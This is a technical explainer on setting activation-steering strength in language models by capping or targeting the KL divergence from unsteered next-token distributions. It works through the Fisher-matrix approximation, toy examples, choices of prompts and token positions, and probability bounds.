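# Setting activation steering strength by KL divergence from unsteered outputs

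## Steering vectors, their strength and KL divergence

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour without changing its weights. A researcher finds a direction in the model's internal activations that is associated with a trait, such as flattery, refusal or cheerfulness, and adds a vector along that direction as the model processes text. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) compares this approach with older methods, which change the weights (finetuning), the prompt, or how words are chosen at output. Steering needs little data and no training run, but the researcher must decide how large the added vector should be.

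### From the residual stream to the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It holds a vector for every token in the text. In GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, this vector is a list of 1,600 numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, of which Meta's Llama 2 7B has 32. Each layer computes something from the vector and those of earlier tokens, then adds the result back in. The running total is called the residual stream, a term Turner and colleagues take from Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Because each layer adds to the stream, what it adds can remain available to later layers. *Talking Heads*, a study of how layers communicate, found features that early layers write into small subspaces of the stream and later layers read out. A vector added from outside at a middle layer can reach the output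 in the same way.

After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into one raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. This gives the next-token distribution, a set of positive probabilities that add up to one. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 1.95, 0.69 and 0, the exponentials would be about 7, 2 and 1, and the probabilities about 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The model draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and starts again.

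### Building and adding a steering vector

Turner and colleagues built their vectors from a single pair of prompts. They ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the residual stream at one layer each time, and subtracted the second recording from the first. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, replaced the single pair with hundreds. Each of their pairs consists of one multiple-choice question written out twice, identical except for the answer letter at the end: one letter stands for the behaviour under study, the other for its opposite. The steering vector is the mean difference between the activations at that letter:

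v_raw = (1/N) Σ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)]

Here h(xᵢ⁺) and h(xᵢ⁻) are the activations for the two members of pair i, and N is the number of pairs. Whatever the two members share cancels in the subtraction, and the quirks of single questions tend to wash out in the average. During generation Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every token position after the user's prompt. With the vector scaled to length one and called v, the operation is

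h′ = h + c·v

and c, the strength, is the length of the push. A negative c pushes towards the opposite behaviour. Many papers skip the scaling and multiply v_raw itself, in which case their coefficient counts copies of the original difference.

The method assumes that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. Even where that holds, the mean difference only estimates the right direction. Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026), in *Steering by Influence*, argue that such averages include unrelated concepts and noise, and that a few tokens dominate them. If they are right, part of the added vector causes unintended changes, and a larger c increases those along with the intended behaviour.

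### Too little and too much

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered thirteen Llama, Qwen and Gemma models as they wrote summaries, using unscaled vectors and coefficients from −5 to 5. When they steered towards a topic, coefficients between −1 and 1 had a fairly small effect. Topic scores rose until the coefficient reached 2, but at 5 the text broke down and the scores fell. Toxicity in an 8-billion-parameter Llama did not change until the coefficient reached 2, which they attribute to the model's safety training. Above 2, quality dropped in every model. The models first invented facts that suited the steering (a summary steered towards a cheerful tone would include good news absent from the article), then repeated words in loops. Larger models tolerated stronger steering. Turner and colleagues report a similar failure: with a wedding vector at a coefficient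 of 100, GPT-2-XL produced broken sentences that kept returning to the word "wedding".

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) provides some theory behind this pattern by analysing a simplified language model that has learned its training data perfectly. As strength grows, the probability of the target concept rises along an S-shaped curve, but the probabilities of most individual tokens rise, peak and then decline, until a handful of tokens have all the probability. Near zero, cross-entropy, the model's average surprise at real text, increases with the square of the strength, so even slight steering makes this model's predictions worse. The paper also derives a result for actual transformers, which normalise the final vector before computing logits. Because of this normalisation, a very large push outweighs everything else in the stream, and the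 logits approach those of the steering vector alone, whatever the prompt. Tests on eleven language models showed the predicted dip in cross-entropy around zero strength and the plateau at large strengths. The S-shaped curve mostly appeared too, with exceptions where punctuation dominated the output.

The usable range of strengths lies between no effect and nonsense, but the vector itself doesn't show where. Most researchers find it by trial. Turner and colleagues tuned the coefficient and the layer together, and their successful examples use coefficients from 1 to 15. Panickssery and colleagues tried a wide range of multipliers, then restricted it after both human readers and GPT-4 rated the text lower at the higher ones. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) searches more systematically. He tests nine coefficients from −2 to 2 and keeps the one with the largest behavioural gain among those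 that lower the score on any of three capability benchmarks by no more than a set limit (1, 3 or 5 percentage points), after an allowance for sampling error. The 
chosen coefficient is still specific to one vector at one layer of one model. In the analysis by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the peak for each token also shifts with the prompt, so a coefficient that suits one prompt may be too strong for another.

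### Three rules for the strength

Much of the difficulty is that a steering coefficient of 2 means little without a unit. Researchers have addressed this problem in three ways.

The simplest way to set steering strength is to use a fixed vector length. *Steering Awareness* (2025) keeps each vector at the length of its mean difference, so a coefficient of 1 adds exactly one observed mean difference. This makes behaviours harder to compare, because some mean differences are longer than others. Panickssery and colleagues therefore rescale the vectors for all behaviours at a given layer to a common length, as does Raj. Giving interventions equal length before comparing them is called norm matching. Panickssery and colleagues did not match norms across layers, because the residual stream grows longer through the model and they wanted to keep the vectors' natural length at each depth. They acknowledge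 that this may have skewed their search for the best layer.

The second rule scales the strength with the length of the activations, which varies widely between models. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) measured the average residual-stream length at the steered layer of three models and found about 1,577 in a Qwen model, 772 in a Gemma and 35 in a Llama. An added vector of length 10 is therefore more than a quarter as long as the typical activation in that Llama, but well under one per cent as long in that Qwen. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) sets the length of the added vector to a chosen coefficient times the average activation length over a set of negative examples. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) instead uses a multiple of the length of the activation being edited, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, so the length of the added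 vector varies from token to token.

Relative-norm scaling, as this rule is called, still requires choosing a multiple, and a natural choice such as 1 can be too large. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steers a vision-language model towards fear, reports activation lengths of roughly 244 to 391, against 33 to 59 for the fear vectors. A multiple of 1 would have made the added vector about seven times larger than any contrast in the data, and the study went back to the fear vector's own length to avoid degenerate output. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* claims that a given multiple means the same thing at every layer and in every model. This is true geometrically, but whether equal multiples have equal effects is an empirical question.

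The third rule uses the model's output instead of lengths, adjusting c until the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered next-token distributions reaches a set amount. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) treats this amount as a ceiling and takes the largest candidate strength whose divergence stays below it. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) treats it as a target and searches for the c at which each direction produces a divergence between 0.09 and 0.11 nats on neutral prompts, which are unrelated to the behaviour. The amount can also come from another intervention. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rescales one change to the activations until its divergence equals that of a reference change on the same input. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) studies theoretically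 how large the divergence can become when a unit vector is added at a given strength.

### KL divergence, with an example

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For an unsteered distribution p and a steered distribution q over the same tokens it is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(i) · ln[ p(i) / q(i) ]

with the sum running over every token i in the vocabulary. Natural logarithms give the result in units called nats. Take the three-token vocabulary again, with p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and suppose that steering changes the probabilities to q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

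| Token | p (unsteered) | q (steered) | p · ln(p/q) | q · ln(q/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2355 | −0.1682 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.0811 | 0.1216 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.0693 | 0.1386 |
| Sum | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.085 | 0.092 |

The first sum is the forward KL, 0.085 nats. It measures how much lower the log-probability of tokens sampled from the unsteered model is, on average, under the steered model. A drop of 0.085 nats corresponds to about 8 per cent less probability per token, as a geometric mean. The second sum, 0.092 nats, is the reverse KL, which measures how much lower the log-probability of tokens sampled from the steered model is, on average, under the unsteered model. The two are close here because the change is mild, but they can differ widely when it is larger. If steering reduced the probability of token A to zero, the forward KL would be infinite, while the reverse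 KL would remain finite. Both are zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Researchers have several reasons to treat a cap on KL divergence as a cap on how much steering disturbs the model. KL divergence is summed over the whole vocabulary, so it includes changes to tokens the researcher was not watching. Computing it requires only the steered and unsteered distributions for the same text, with no labelled answers or benchmark, and its unit is the same wherever the vector was added. Developers who trained language models from human feedback had already used KL divergence in a similar way. They reduced the reward in proportion to the model's KL divergence from its starting version, to keep it from drifting into strange text that happened to score well. Taimeskhanov and colleagues provide a further reason by analysing an idealised model whose unsteered distribution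 matches the data exactly, so that the rise in cross-entropy under steering equals the forward KL averaged over contexts. Real models match their data less well, which weakens the connection between KL and lost performance.

KL divergence does not distinguish good changes from bad ones. It would be 0.085 nats whether token A were a refusal that the researcher wanted to suppress or the correct answer to a sum. On a prompt where the behaviour appears, the intended effect also adds to the total. One remedy is to measure KL on neutral prompts, as Luo and colleagues do. Zhang and colleagues also tried a variant that uses the evaluated input. They removed the two answer tokens they were studying, rescaled the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and matched the KL of the resulting distributions.

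KL divergence therefore has two uses in steering. It can set the strength, by giving a limit or target for how far the output moves, and it can measure unwanted change on text that the steering should not affect. A researcher who picks c by its length can afterwards use KL on neutral prompts to check for side effects. But if every vector's strength has been adjusted to produce 0.1 nats on those prompts, KL on them can no longer show which vector does less harm, because it is the same for all of them.

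## Why vectors of equal length change the output by different amounts

Two vectors of equal length added at the same layer can change a model's predictions by very different amounts. For small strengths, a formula gives the size of the change in terms of how strongly the later layers convert the vector into changes in the logits and the probability the model gave each token before steering.

### Deriving the small-step formula

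The layers after the steered one turn the activation h into a vector of logits z. Over a small enough distance they behave almost linearly, so adding c·v changes the logits by about

δ = c·Jv

J is the Jacobian of those layers, a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each coordinate of h. Each entry is the rate at which one logit changes with one coordinate. If a researcher adds the vector at several token positions, J is the sum of the Jacobians from those positions.

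To get from logits to KL divergence, write A(z) for the logarithm of Σ exp(zᵢ), the total by which softmax divides. The log-probability of token i is then zᵢ − A(z). Putting this into the definition of forward KL gives an exact expression:

KL(p ‖ q) = A(z + δ) − A(z) − Σ pᵢδᵢ

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, start from this identity. They argue that two activations should count as close when they lead to similar predictions, whatever the Euclidean distance between them. The slope of A with respect to each logit is that token's probability, so to first order A rises by Σ pᵢδᵢ, and the last term cancels this rise. The second-order part remains:

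KL ≈ ½ [Σ pᵢδᵢ² − (Σ pᵢδᵢ)²]

The bracket is the variance of the logit shift, with each token weighted by its unsteered probability. KL is therefore about half that variance. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, derive the same result for vectors added just before the logits. They work with reverse KL, but the two directions of KL share this term and differ only from the third power of c onwards. Substituting δ = c·Jv gives

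KL ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv, where F = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

F is the local Fisher matrix, and vᵀFv is the variance that one unit of v produces in the logits. Doubling the steering coefficient c quadruples the KL. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves this quadratic form for intermediate layers, where most steering takes place.

The later layers are nonlinear, but *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), which traces predictions back to input tokens, shows that their curvature adds nothing to the c² term. KL is at its minimum when the output is unchanged, so its slope there is zero, and the network's curvature is multiplied by that slope. The matrix F is therefore the exact second derivative of KL at zero strength, even though it uses only the network's first derivatives.

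### A three-token example

If the hidden state is the vector of logits, J drops out of the formula. The three tokens from before have probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). A push that raises the logit of a token with probability p by one has variance p(1 − p), so the formula gives ½ · 0.7 · 0.3 = 0.105 nats for token A, while the exact forward KL is ln(1 + 0.7(e − 1)) − 0.7 = 0.090 nats. The table gives the same calculation for other pushes of length one.

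| Push of length 1 | KL by the formula | Exact forward KL | Strength for 0.01 nats, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| A up | 0.105 | 0.090 | 0.31 |
| B up | 0.080 | 0.095 | 0.35 |
| C up | 0.045 | 0.059 | 0.47 |
| A up and B down, equally | 0.163 | 0.128 | 0.25 |
| All three up, equally | 0 | 0 | no limit |

The last push produces zero KL divergence because softmax depends only on differences between logits. Raising every logit by the same amount leaves every probability unchanged, however long the vector is. Moving A and B apart produces the largest KL divergence in the table because it changes the balance between the two most likely tokens.

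Solving the formula for c gives the strengths in the last column, c = √(2κ / vᵀFv) for a budget κ. These strengths are close to correct at this small budget. A push of 0.31 on A produces 0.0096 nats of KL divergence, and a push of 0.47 on C produces 0.0113.

### How uneven real models are

In a real model, J also varies with direction. Wang and colleagues attribute part of this variation to the output distribution. That distribution usually concentrates on a few plausible tokens, so only directions that change the balance among those tokens raise the KL divergence much. The layers between the steered layer and the output can add to the variation, because the Jacobian from an early layer is a product of many layers' Jacobians, and any unevenness in these can compound.

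In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) measured a closely related matrix in Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Its entries are the second derivatives, with respect to the steering vector, of a loss that falls as a chosen token becomes more likely (for example "Great", for positive sentiment). The matrix is the sum of two parts. The first is F evaluated at the steered activation, averaged over prompts and multiplied by the squared strength. The second comes from the curvature of the later layers, and it remains here because this loss has a nonzero slope, whereas the slope of KL is zero at the unsteered activation. They state that the first part typically dominates.

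Across 36 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, the ratio between the largest and smallest curvature ranged from 50 to 3,727. If F were equally uneven, two vectors of equal length could differ in KL by those factors, and the strengths needed to reach the same KL could differ by factors of 7 to 61. These are extremes, estimated from twelve prompts per behaviour, and an ordinary steering vector mixes sensitive and insensitive directions. But if just 3 per cent of a vector's squared length lies along directions 100 times as sensitive as the rest, that 3 per cent accounts for about three quarters of the KL. Azizi and colleagues found a similar pattern in that the fifteen most sensitive directions held 1 to 5 per cent of the squared length of their mean-difference vectors, yet caused a disproportionate share of the gap between steered and unsteered distributions during generation.

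Length is a poor guide to KL, as measurements by Entesari and colleagues show. They optimised vectors for a reward on a model with 1.2 billion parameters, under several penalties (including one based on F), and then measured the KL summed over each response. Vectors optimised without a penalty had a total length of 475 and a KL of 162 nats. With a direct KL penalty, the length was almost the same, at 459, but the KL was only 120 nats. A rival method produced vectors with a length of 2,632 and a KL of 304 nats, which is more than five times the length of the unpenalised vectors but less than twice their KL. All these vectors are far too long for the quadratic formula to apply, so the results do not test it.

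### The effect of confidence

KL also depends on how certain the model's prediction is, because the variance p(1 − p) shrinks as a token's probability p approaches 0 or 1. Adding 1 to a token's logit produces a KL of about 0.125 nats when the token has probability 0.5, but only 0.005 nats at probability 0.99 and 0.0005 nats at 0.001. To reach a KL of 0.01 nats, the logit must increase by about 0.28 at probability 0.5 and about 1.42 at 0.99, which is five times as much.

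The same vector can therefore cause a large KL divergence where two words are about equally likely and almost none at the next token, if that token completes a fixed phrase. Summing p(1 − p) over the vocabulary gives 1 − Σ pᵢ², a rough measure of how sensitive a distribution is to changes in its logits. It is 0.46 for the toy distribution and about 0.02 when one token has probability 0.99. An average KL over many positions mostly reflects the uncertain ones, which also matters when comparing models that differ in confidence.

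### The target effect at a fixed budget

A researcher usually wants to know how much behaviour changes for a given KL. Let s be a score for the behaviour, such as the difference between two logits, and let ∇s be its gradient with respect to the activation. For a small step the score changes by about c·vᵀ∇s. Inserting the strength that meets the budget gives a formula from Luo and colleagues:

Δs ≈ √(2κ) · vᵀ∇s / √(vᵀFv)

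The numerator measures how well the vector lines up with the behaviour, and the denominator how much it disturbs the predictions.

In the toy model, let s be the logit of C minus the logit of B. Raising C by one unit and lowering B by one unit are changes of equal length, and each increases s by exactly 1. At a KL divergence of 0.01 nats, however, raising C increases s by 0.47 and lowering B increases it by only 0.35, because B is the more likely token and changing its logit by the same amount causes more divergence. Raising A to the same divergence leaves s unchanged. The largest increase at this divergence is 0.55, which comes from raising C twice as far as B is lowered. Wang and colleagues derive the general rule that the optimal direction is the gradient of the score multiplied by the (pseudo-)inverse of F. This multiplication turns the gradient towards directions that cause less KL divergence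 per unit length.

KL matching thus fixes c²vᵀFv and lets the alignment between vector and behaviour vary, which is what a comparison of steering vectors should measure. Under norm matching, which fixes only c, vᵀFv can also vary, so a vector can look effective merely because it disturbs the output more. However, KL matching applies only to the texts on which the researcher measured KL, because J and p both change with the prompt. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares steering directions at equal KL on neutral sentences and warns that they may still disrupt the task itself by different amounts.

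The formula can be checked against experiments by Luo and colleagues at a realistic budget of about 0.1 nats. It predicts that reversing a vector reverses its effect. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, their steering vector changed a score for resisting sycophancy by +4.23 and its opposite changed it by −3.90, which is close to the prediction. The formula also predicts that the effects of random directions average out to nearly zero, since each direction is as likely as its opposite. Yet 320 random directions raised the score by 1.12 on average, about a quarter of the steering vector's effect. Some of this change must come from higher-order terms, which a first-order formula leaves out, perhaps because almost any disturbance weakens the model's existing preference. Luo and colleagues describe matched KL as "an operating point rather than a dose" and caution against extrapolating results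 from one budget to another.

### Where the formula fails

The formula uses the variance at the unsteered distribution, but the variance changes as the logits move. Exact forward KL is half a weighted average of the variance along the whole path from the unsteered to the steered logits. Raising the logit of token A, which already has probability 0.7, moves its probability further from 0.5, so the variance falls along the path and the exact KL is lower than the formula's value. The exact KL is higher than the formula's value for token C, because raising its probability from 0.1 toward 0.5 increases the variance.

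At larger strengths, the formula can reverse the order of two KL values. At a strength of 5 it gives 2.63 nats for A and 1.13 for C, while the exact values are 1.15 and 2.26. A already has more than 99 per cent of the probability at that strength, so there is little left to move. Its forward KL keeps rising roughly in proportion to c instead of c², and its reverse KL can never exceed ln(1/0.7), or 0.36 nats. This saturation occurs even when the logits respond linearly to the vector. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports KL curves that resembled a step function, flat at first and then steep, even for linear changes made just before the logits. A quadratic start would look flat on such a plot, since a tenth of the strength produces a hundredth of the KL.

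Curvature in the later layers is a separate source of error. It doesn't affect the c² term, but the Jacobian measured at c = 0 is not enough to determine the terms from c³ onwards. *Transformer Field Theory* (2026) measures departures from linearity by increasing the size of a perturbation and recording the gap between the actual and linearly predicted responses, as a fraction of the prediction. It also tests whether the response to two perturbations applied together equals the sum of their separate responses. The linear approximation held only within a bounded range near zero.

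For larger steps Entesari and colleagues prove a bound that holds at any strength when the vector enters just before the logits:

KL ≤ ½ Σ δᵢ²

The variance of the logit shifts never exceeds the sum of their squares, whatever the probabilities, so the bound follows from the path average. It is safe but very loose, because it ignores the probabilities. It gives 0.5 nats for every row of the toy table, including the push that changes nothing. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, if every logit moved up or down by 0.1 regardless of its probability, the bound would be 500 nats and the actual KL about 0.005. A much tighter bound uses the gap between the largest and smallest logit shifts. The variance is at most a quarter of that gap squared, so KL is at most an eighth of the gap squared. This gives 0.125 nats for a unit push on one token and 0.005 for the large vocabulary. At a middle layer, a bound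 must also account for the nonlinearity of the layers between there and the output. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* uses the first and second derivatives of those layers to do this, and obtains a safe strength in closed form.

### Beyond small steps

The simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, which has learned its training data perfectly, shows what happens at strengths where the quadratic no longer applies. Each context has its own embedding, which can take any value, and a single matrix turns the steered embedding into logits, with no layers in between. Concepts are separate groups of tokens. Every context belongs to one concept, and a token is more likely after contexts that belong to its own concept.

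Under these assumptions a mean-difference vector shifts the logit of each token z by c·M(z), apart from a constant that softmax ignores. M(z) is the average log-probability of z after contexts with the target concept, minus its average after contexts without it. (Here c multiplies the unscaled mean difference.) The steered probability is therefore proportional to p(z)·exp(c·M(z)), and its logarithm grows at the rate

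M(z) − (average of M under the steered distribution)

A token's probability rises as long as its M is above the current average. Stronger steering raises that average because it shifts probability toward tokens with high M. The average eventually exceeds the M of every token except those with the largest M, and each token's probability starts to fall once the average passes its M. Most tokens therefore have a single peak in probability. Tokens of the target concept have a higher M than the others, so they peak later.

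If A, B and C had M values of 0, 1 and 2, B's probability would rise from 0.20 to a peak of about 0.27 at a strength of 0.97, then fall to 0.09 at a strength of 3, where C's would be almost 0.90. Strong steering would make B less likely than it was at the start, even though the steering favours B.

Adding up the probabilities of the target concept's tokens gives the S-shaped curve, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues express as a hyperbolic tangent. Other concepts have more varied curves. Some decline steadily, while a concept that contains neither the highest nor the lowest values of M loses all its probability at both extremes of strength. Near zero strength, cross-entropy rises by ½c² times the variance of M, averaged over contexts. This is the half-variance formula again, with M as the logit shift per unit of strength.

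Earlier experiments had suggested that cross-entropy grows with c², and according to the theory this holds only for small c. Tests on real models supported the theory on this point, but its prediction about which tokens dominate at large strengths was less reliable. Those tokens tended to have the most extreme values of M when the researchers steered at the final layer, but generally not when they steered at intermediate layers. One would expect the simplified model to fail at intermediate layers, since it leaves out the later layers.

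In real models, the normalisation before the logits makes the output approach a fixed distribution as c grows. That distribution gives every token some probability, so forward KL from the unsteered model approaches a finite value. If the KL budget is large enough, a given vector may therefore not reach it at any strength.

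## Defining the budget: prompts, token positions, direction of KL and size

A KL budget means little unless the researcher says how they measured KL. KL varies with the model's confidence, so the measured value depends on which prompts and token positions are averaged. The researcher must also choose the direction of KL, which part of the vocabulary to include and how to summarise results across prompts.

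### Prompts

Neutral text is the natural choice for limiting side effects, because any KL on it is unwanted. Luo and colleagues choose each strength using only KL on neutral prompts, which they keep separate from the behaviour data, so behaviour scores cannot influence the choice. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* uses 200 sentences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

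However, KL on neutral text may be a poor predictor of how much steering disrupts other text. Wikipedia sentences differ from what people type into a chatbot, and methods that steer only some activations make the problem worse. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* also tests a method that rotates an activation only when its angle to the steering direction meets a condition. Neutral text meets this condition less often than task text, so a KL limit set on neutral text can allow much more change on task text.

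A sample of ordinary user requests is closer to how people will use the steered model, but some requests will bring out the steered behaviour. If 5 per cent do, and each has a KL of 1 nat, they add 0.05 nats to the mean, which is half of a 0.1-nat budget. A researcher can avoid this by labelling the requests and reporting KL separately for those that involve the behaviour.

Measuring KL on task inputs shows how much the vector changes the output where it is meant to be used. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, which steers models towards shorter reasoning, estimates its safe strength from 50 activations recorded on mathematics problems. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) steer towards positive sentiment and truthful answers. They measure KL on labelled sentences and on questions with candidate answers,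 and keep separate texts for the final test. Zhang and colleagues measure KL on the same input they are evaluating.

On task inputs, KL also includes the intended change. Suppose a model answers a question with "Yes" at probability 0.6 and "No" at 0.3, with all other tokens sharing the remaining 0.1. A vector that swaps the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" and changes nothing else produces a KL of 0.21 nats, all of it intended. A budget of 0.1 nats would stop the swap partway, with "Yes" at about 0.39 and "No" at 0.51.

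Zhang and colleagues separate the parts of the total. If P_A is the unsteered probability of all answer tokens together, then

KL(p ‖ q) = KL(answers against the rest) + P_A · KL(within the answers) + (1 − P_A) · KL(within the rest)

The first term compares only two totals, the probability of giving any of the answers and the probability of everything else. The other terms compare the distributions within each group after rescaling them to sum to one. In the example, the middle term accounts for all 0.21 nats. Another vector could produce the same 0.21 nats by redistributing probability among the remaining tokens while leaving the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" unchanged, and the total KL divergence would not distinguish the two vectors.

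### Token positions

Measuring KL divergence only on the next token after each prompt takes the least compute, with one steered and one unsteered run of the model per prompt. This suits tasks that a single token decides, such as Zhang and colleagues' tests of whether a model continues a sentence with "is" or "are", but it misses changes that build up as the model writes. Measuring over a fixed number of tokens, such as the 16 that Luo and colleagues use, captures some of these changes, and measuring over whole responses captures all of them.

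KL for a whole response follows from the KL of its tokens. A model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for each token, so the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities is a sum over tokens. Averaging that sum over responses gives the chain rule:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₜ E[ KL( P(· | y<t) ‖ Q(· | y<t) ) ], with y<t written by P

P and Q are distributions over whole responses, and y<t is the part of the response before token t. The prefixes always come from the first distribution in the KL divergence, so sequence-level forward KL averages over text generated by the unsteered model, and reverse KL over text generated by the steered model. Entesari and colleagues state this rule for reverse KL.

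The choice of text can matter more than the change at any one token. Suppose that steering raises the probability of an unusual opening word from 0.01 to 0.1. After any other opening, the two models make identical predictions. After the unusual one, the KL divergence between them is 1 nat in either direction at each of the next ten tokens, perhaps because the steered model falls into a loop. Forward KL for the sequence is then 0.07 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.17 nats, while reverse KL is 0.14 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.14 nats, mostly because the steered model produces the unusual word ten times as often as the unsteered model.

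Many researchers instead score fixed text, such as sentences from a dataset. They feed both models the same tokens and average the KL across positions. This removes sampling noise and tests every vector on the same contexts. Kaneko and colleagues use this method to set strengths. But the average is not the sequence KL of either model, and it leaves out the contexts that steering creates. For example, if a vector makes a model repeat itself, a dataset of well-written sentences will contain few prefixes in which the repetition has already begun.

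For weak steering the difference is small, at least for vectors added just before the logits. Entesari and colleagues split the gradient of sequence KL into a direct effect on the current token and an indirect effect through the text that follows. As the vectors shrink, the direct effect falls in proportion to their length, but the indirect effect falls in proportion to the square of their length. The guarantee applies to responses of fixed length and does not cover large vectors.

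A researcher who scores several tokens must also state whether the KL is summed or averaged over them. Suppose steering produces a KL of 1.6 nats at the first token of a reply, enough to turn most refusals into agreement, and zero at the next 15. The sum is 1.6 nats but the average is 0.1. Averaging hides changes concentrated in a few decisive tokens, while a sum grows with the length of the response and so can penalise a vector for making the model write more.

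### Forward or reverse KL

Forward KL is most sensitive to outputs that the model stops producing under steering, and reverse KL to outputs that it starts producing.

Suppose a customer-service model opens one reply in 10,000 with an insult, and steering raises this to one in ten without changing the relative frequencies of the other openings. Forward KL is 0.10 nats and reverse KL is 0.60, so a forward budget slightly above 0.1 would allow this vector. Now suppose the unsteered model admits uncertainty at the start of one reply in ten, and steering reduces this to one in 10,000. Forward KL is now 0.60 nats and reverse KL is 0.10, so a reverse budget of the same size would allow steering to remove almost all of these admissions.

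The two directions agree when steering changes every logit only slightly, but a small KL does not guarantee that the logit changes are small. A forward budget of 0.01 nats allows a token's probability to rise from 0.0001 to about 0.0105, a hundredfold increase, while the same reverse budget limits it to about 0.0038. Forward KL is better for preserving what a model already does, and reverse KL is better for catching new kinds of output. Once a researcher has both distributions, calculating both KLs takes almost no extra computation, so there is little reason to report only one.

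### Which part of the vocabulary

Computing KL over the full vocabulary requires every logit from both the steered and unsteered models. Researchers who run the model themselves can get these easily, but commercial services often return only the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Storing full distributions over many positions also takes a lot of space.

Truncation can discard much of the divergence. In the earlier three-token example, steering changed the probabilities from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), for a forward KL of 0.085 nats. Dropping the third token and rescaling the other two reduces the KL to 0.054 nats. In the insult example, a list of only the tokens that were likely before steering omits the insult, and the truncated KL is exactly zero because the other openings kept their proportions.

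Combining all unlisted tokens into a single "other" token is safer. Merging tokens never increases KL, so the result is a lower bound on the full value. In the three-token example, listing only the first token and merging the other two gives 0.082 nats, close to the full 0.085. The list should include tokens that are likely under either the steered or the unsteered model, so that tokens made likely by steering get their own entries.

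A researcher can also leave out the tokens that the vector is meant to change, as Zhang and colleagues did with their two answer tokens. Their answer-excluded KL is the last KL in the decomposition above, without its weight. It ignores probability that moves between the answers and the other tokens, so a vector that lowered the combined probability of "is" and "are" from 0.9 to 0.1 could still score zero. Rescaling the remaining probabilities can also exaggerate small effects. If the answers hold 99 per cent of the probability, completely reshuffling the other 1 per cent counts in full, although it would rarely show in the output. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the remaining tokens may still carry information about the answer. Synonyms and alternative spellings are likely examples.

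Many systems sample only from the most likely tokens and set the probability of all others to zero. If steering pushes a token below the cutoff, forward KL computed after this truncation is infinite, so researchers should compute KL from the full distributions.

### Averages and outliers

A mean over prompts can hide severe damage on a few of them. If the KL is 10 nats on one prompt in 100 and zero on the rest, the mean is 0.1 nats, the same as if it were 0.1 on every prompt. At a forward KL of 10 nats, the steered model gives continuations sampled from the unsteered model about 22,000 times less probability than the unsteered model does, as a geometric mean. The median and the 95th percentile over these 100 prompts are both zero.

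An upper quantile is useful when moderate damage affects a sizeable minority of prompts, but as the example shows, it can still miss rarer failures. High quantiles also need many prompts, because with 200 sentences the 99th percentile depends on the two or three largest values. The mean uses every prompt and is more stable, so it makes sense to set the strength by the mean and also report the 95th and 99th percentiles and the maximum. A researcher who worries more about rare failures can add a second limit, such as 1 nat for any single prompt.

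The choice of summary also affects strengths set by a formula. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* bases its safe strength on the median speed, across its 50 activations, at which the logits move along the steering vector, and on the 95th percentile of how much that speed changes. The logits therefore move faster than the formula assumes for about half of the activations. Where they move twice as fast, the main term of the bound on KL is four times as large. KL may still stay within the budget there, because the bound is usually far above the actual KL, but the formula no longer guarantees this for every prompt.

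### From nats to percentage points

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, translates a KL budget into probabilities. For any event E,

|P(E) − Q(E)| ≤ √(KL / 2)

An event here is any set of tokens, such as all the words that could open a refusal. Merging the tokens into two groups, those in E and those outside it, cannot increase KL, so it is enough to prove the inequality for two outcomes. Suppose E has probability a before steering and b afterwards. As b rises above a, forward KL grows at the rate (b − a) / [b(1 − b)]. Since b(1 − b) is never more than ¼, this rate is at least 4(b − a), and integrating from a to b gives at least 2(b − a)². The same argument works when b is below a. Exchanging the two distributions gives the result for reverse KL.

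A budget of 0.001 nats therefore limits the change in any event's probability to about 2 percentage points, 0.01 nats to about 7 points and 0.1 nats to about 22 points. The actual change can be close to the limit. In the three-token example, a forward KL of 0.085 nats gives a limit of 20.6 points, and the probability of the first token falls by 20 points.

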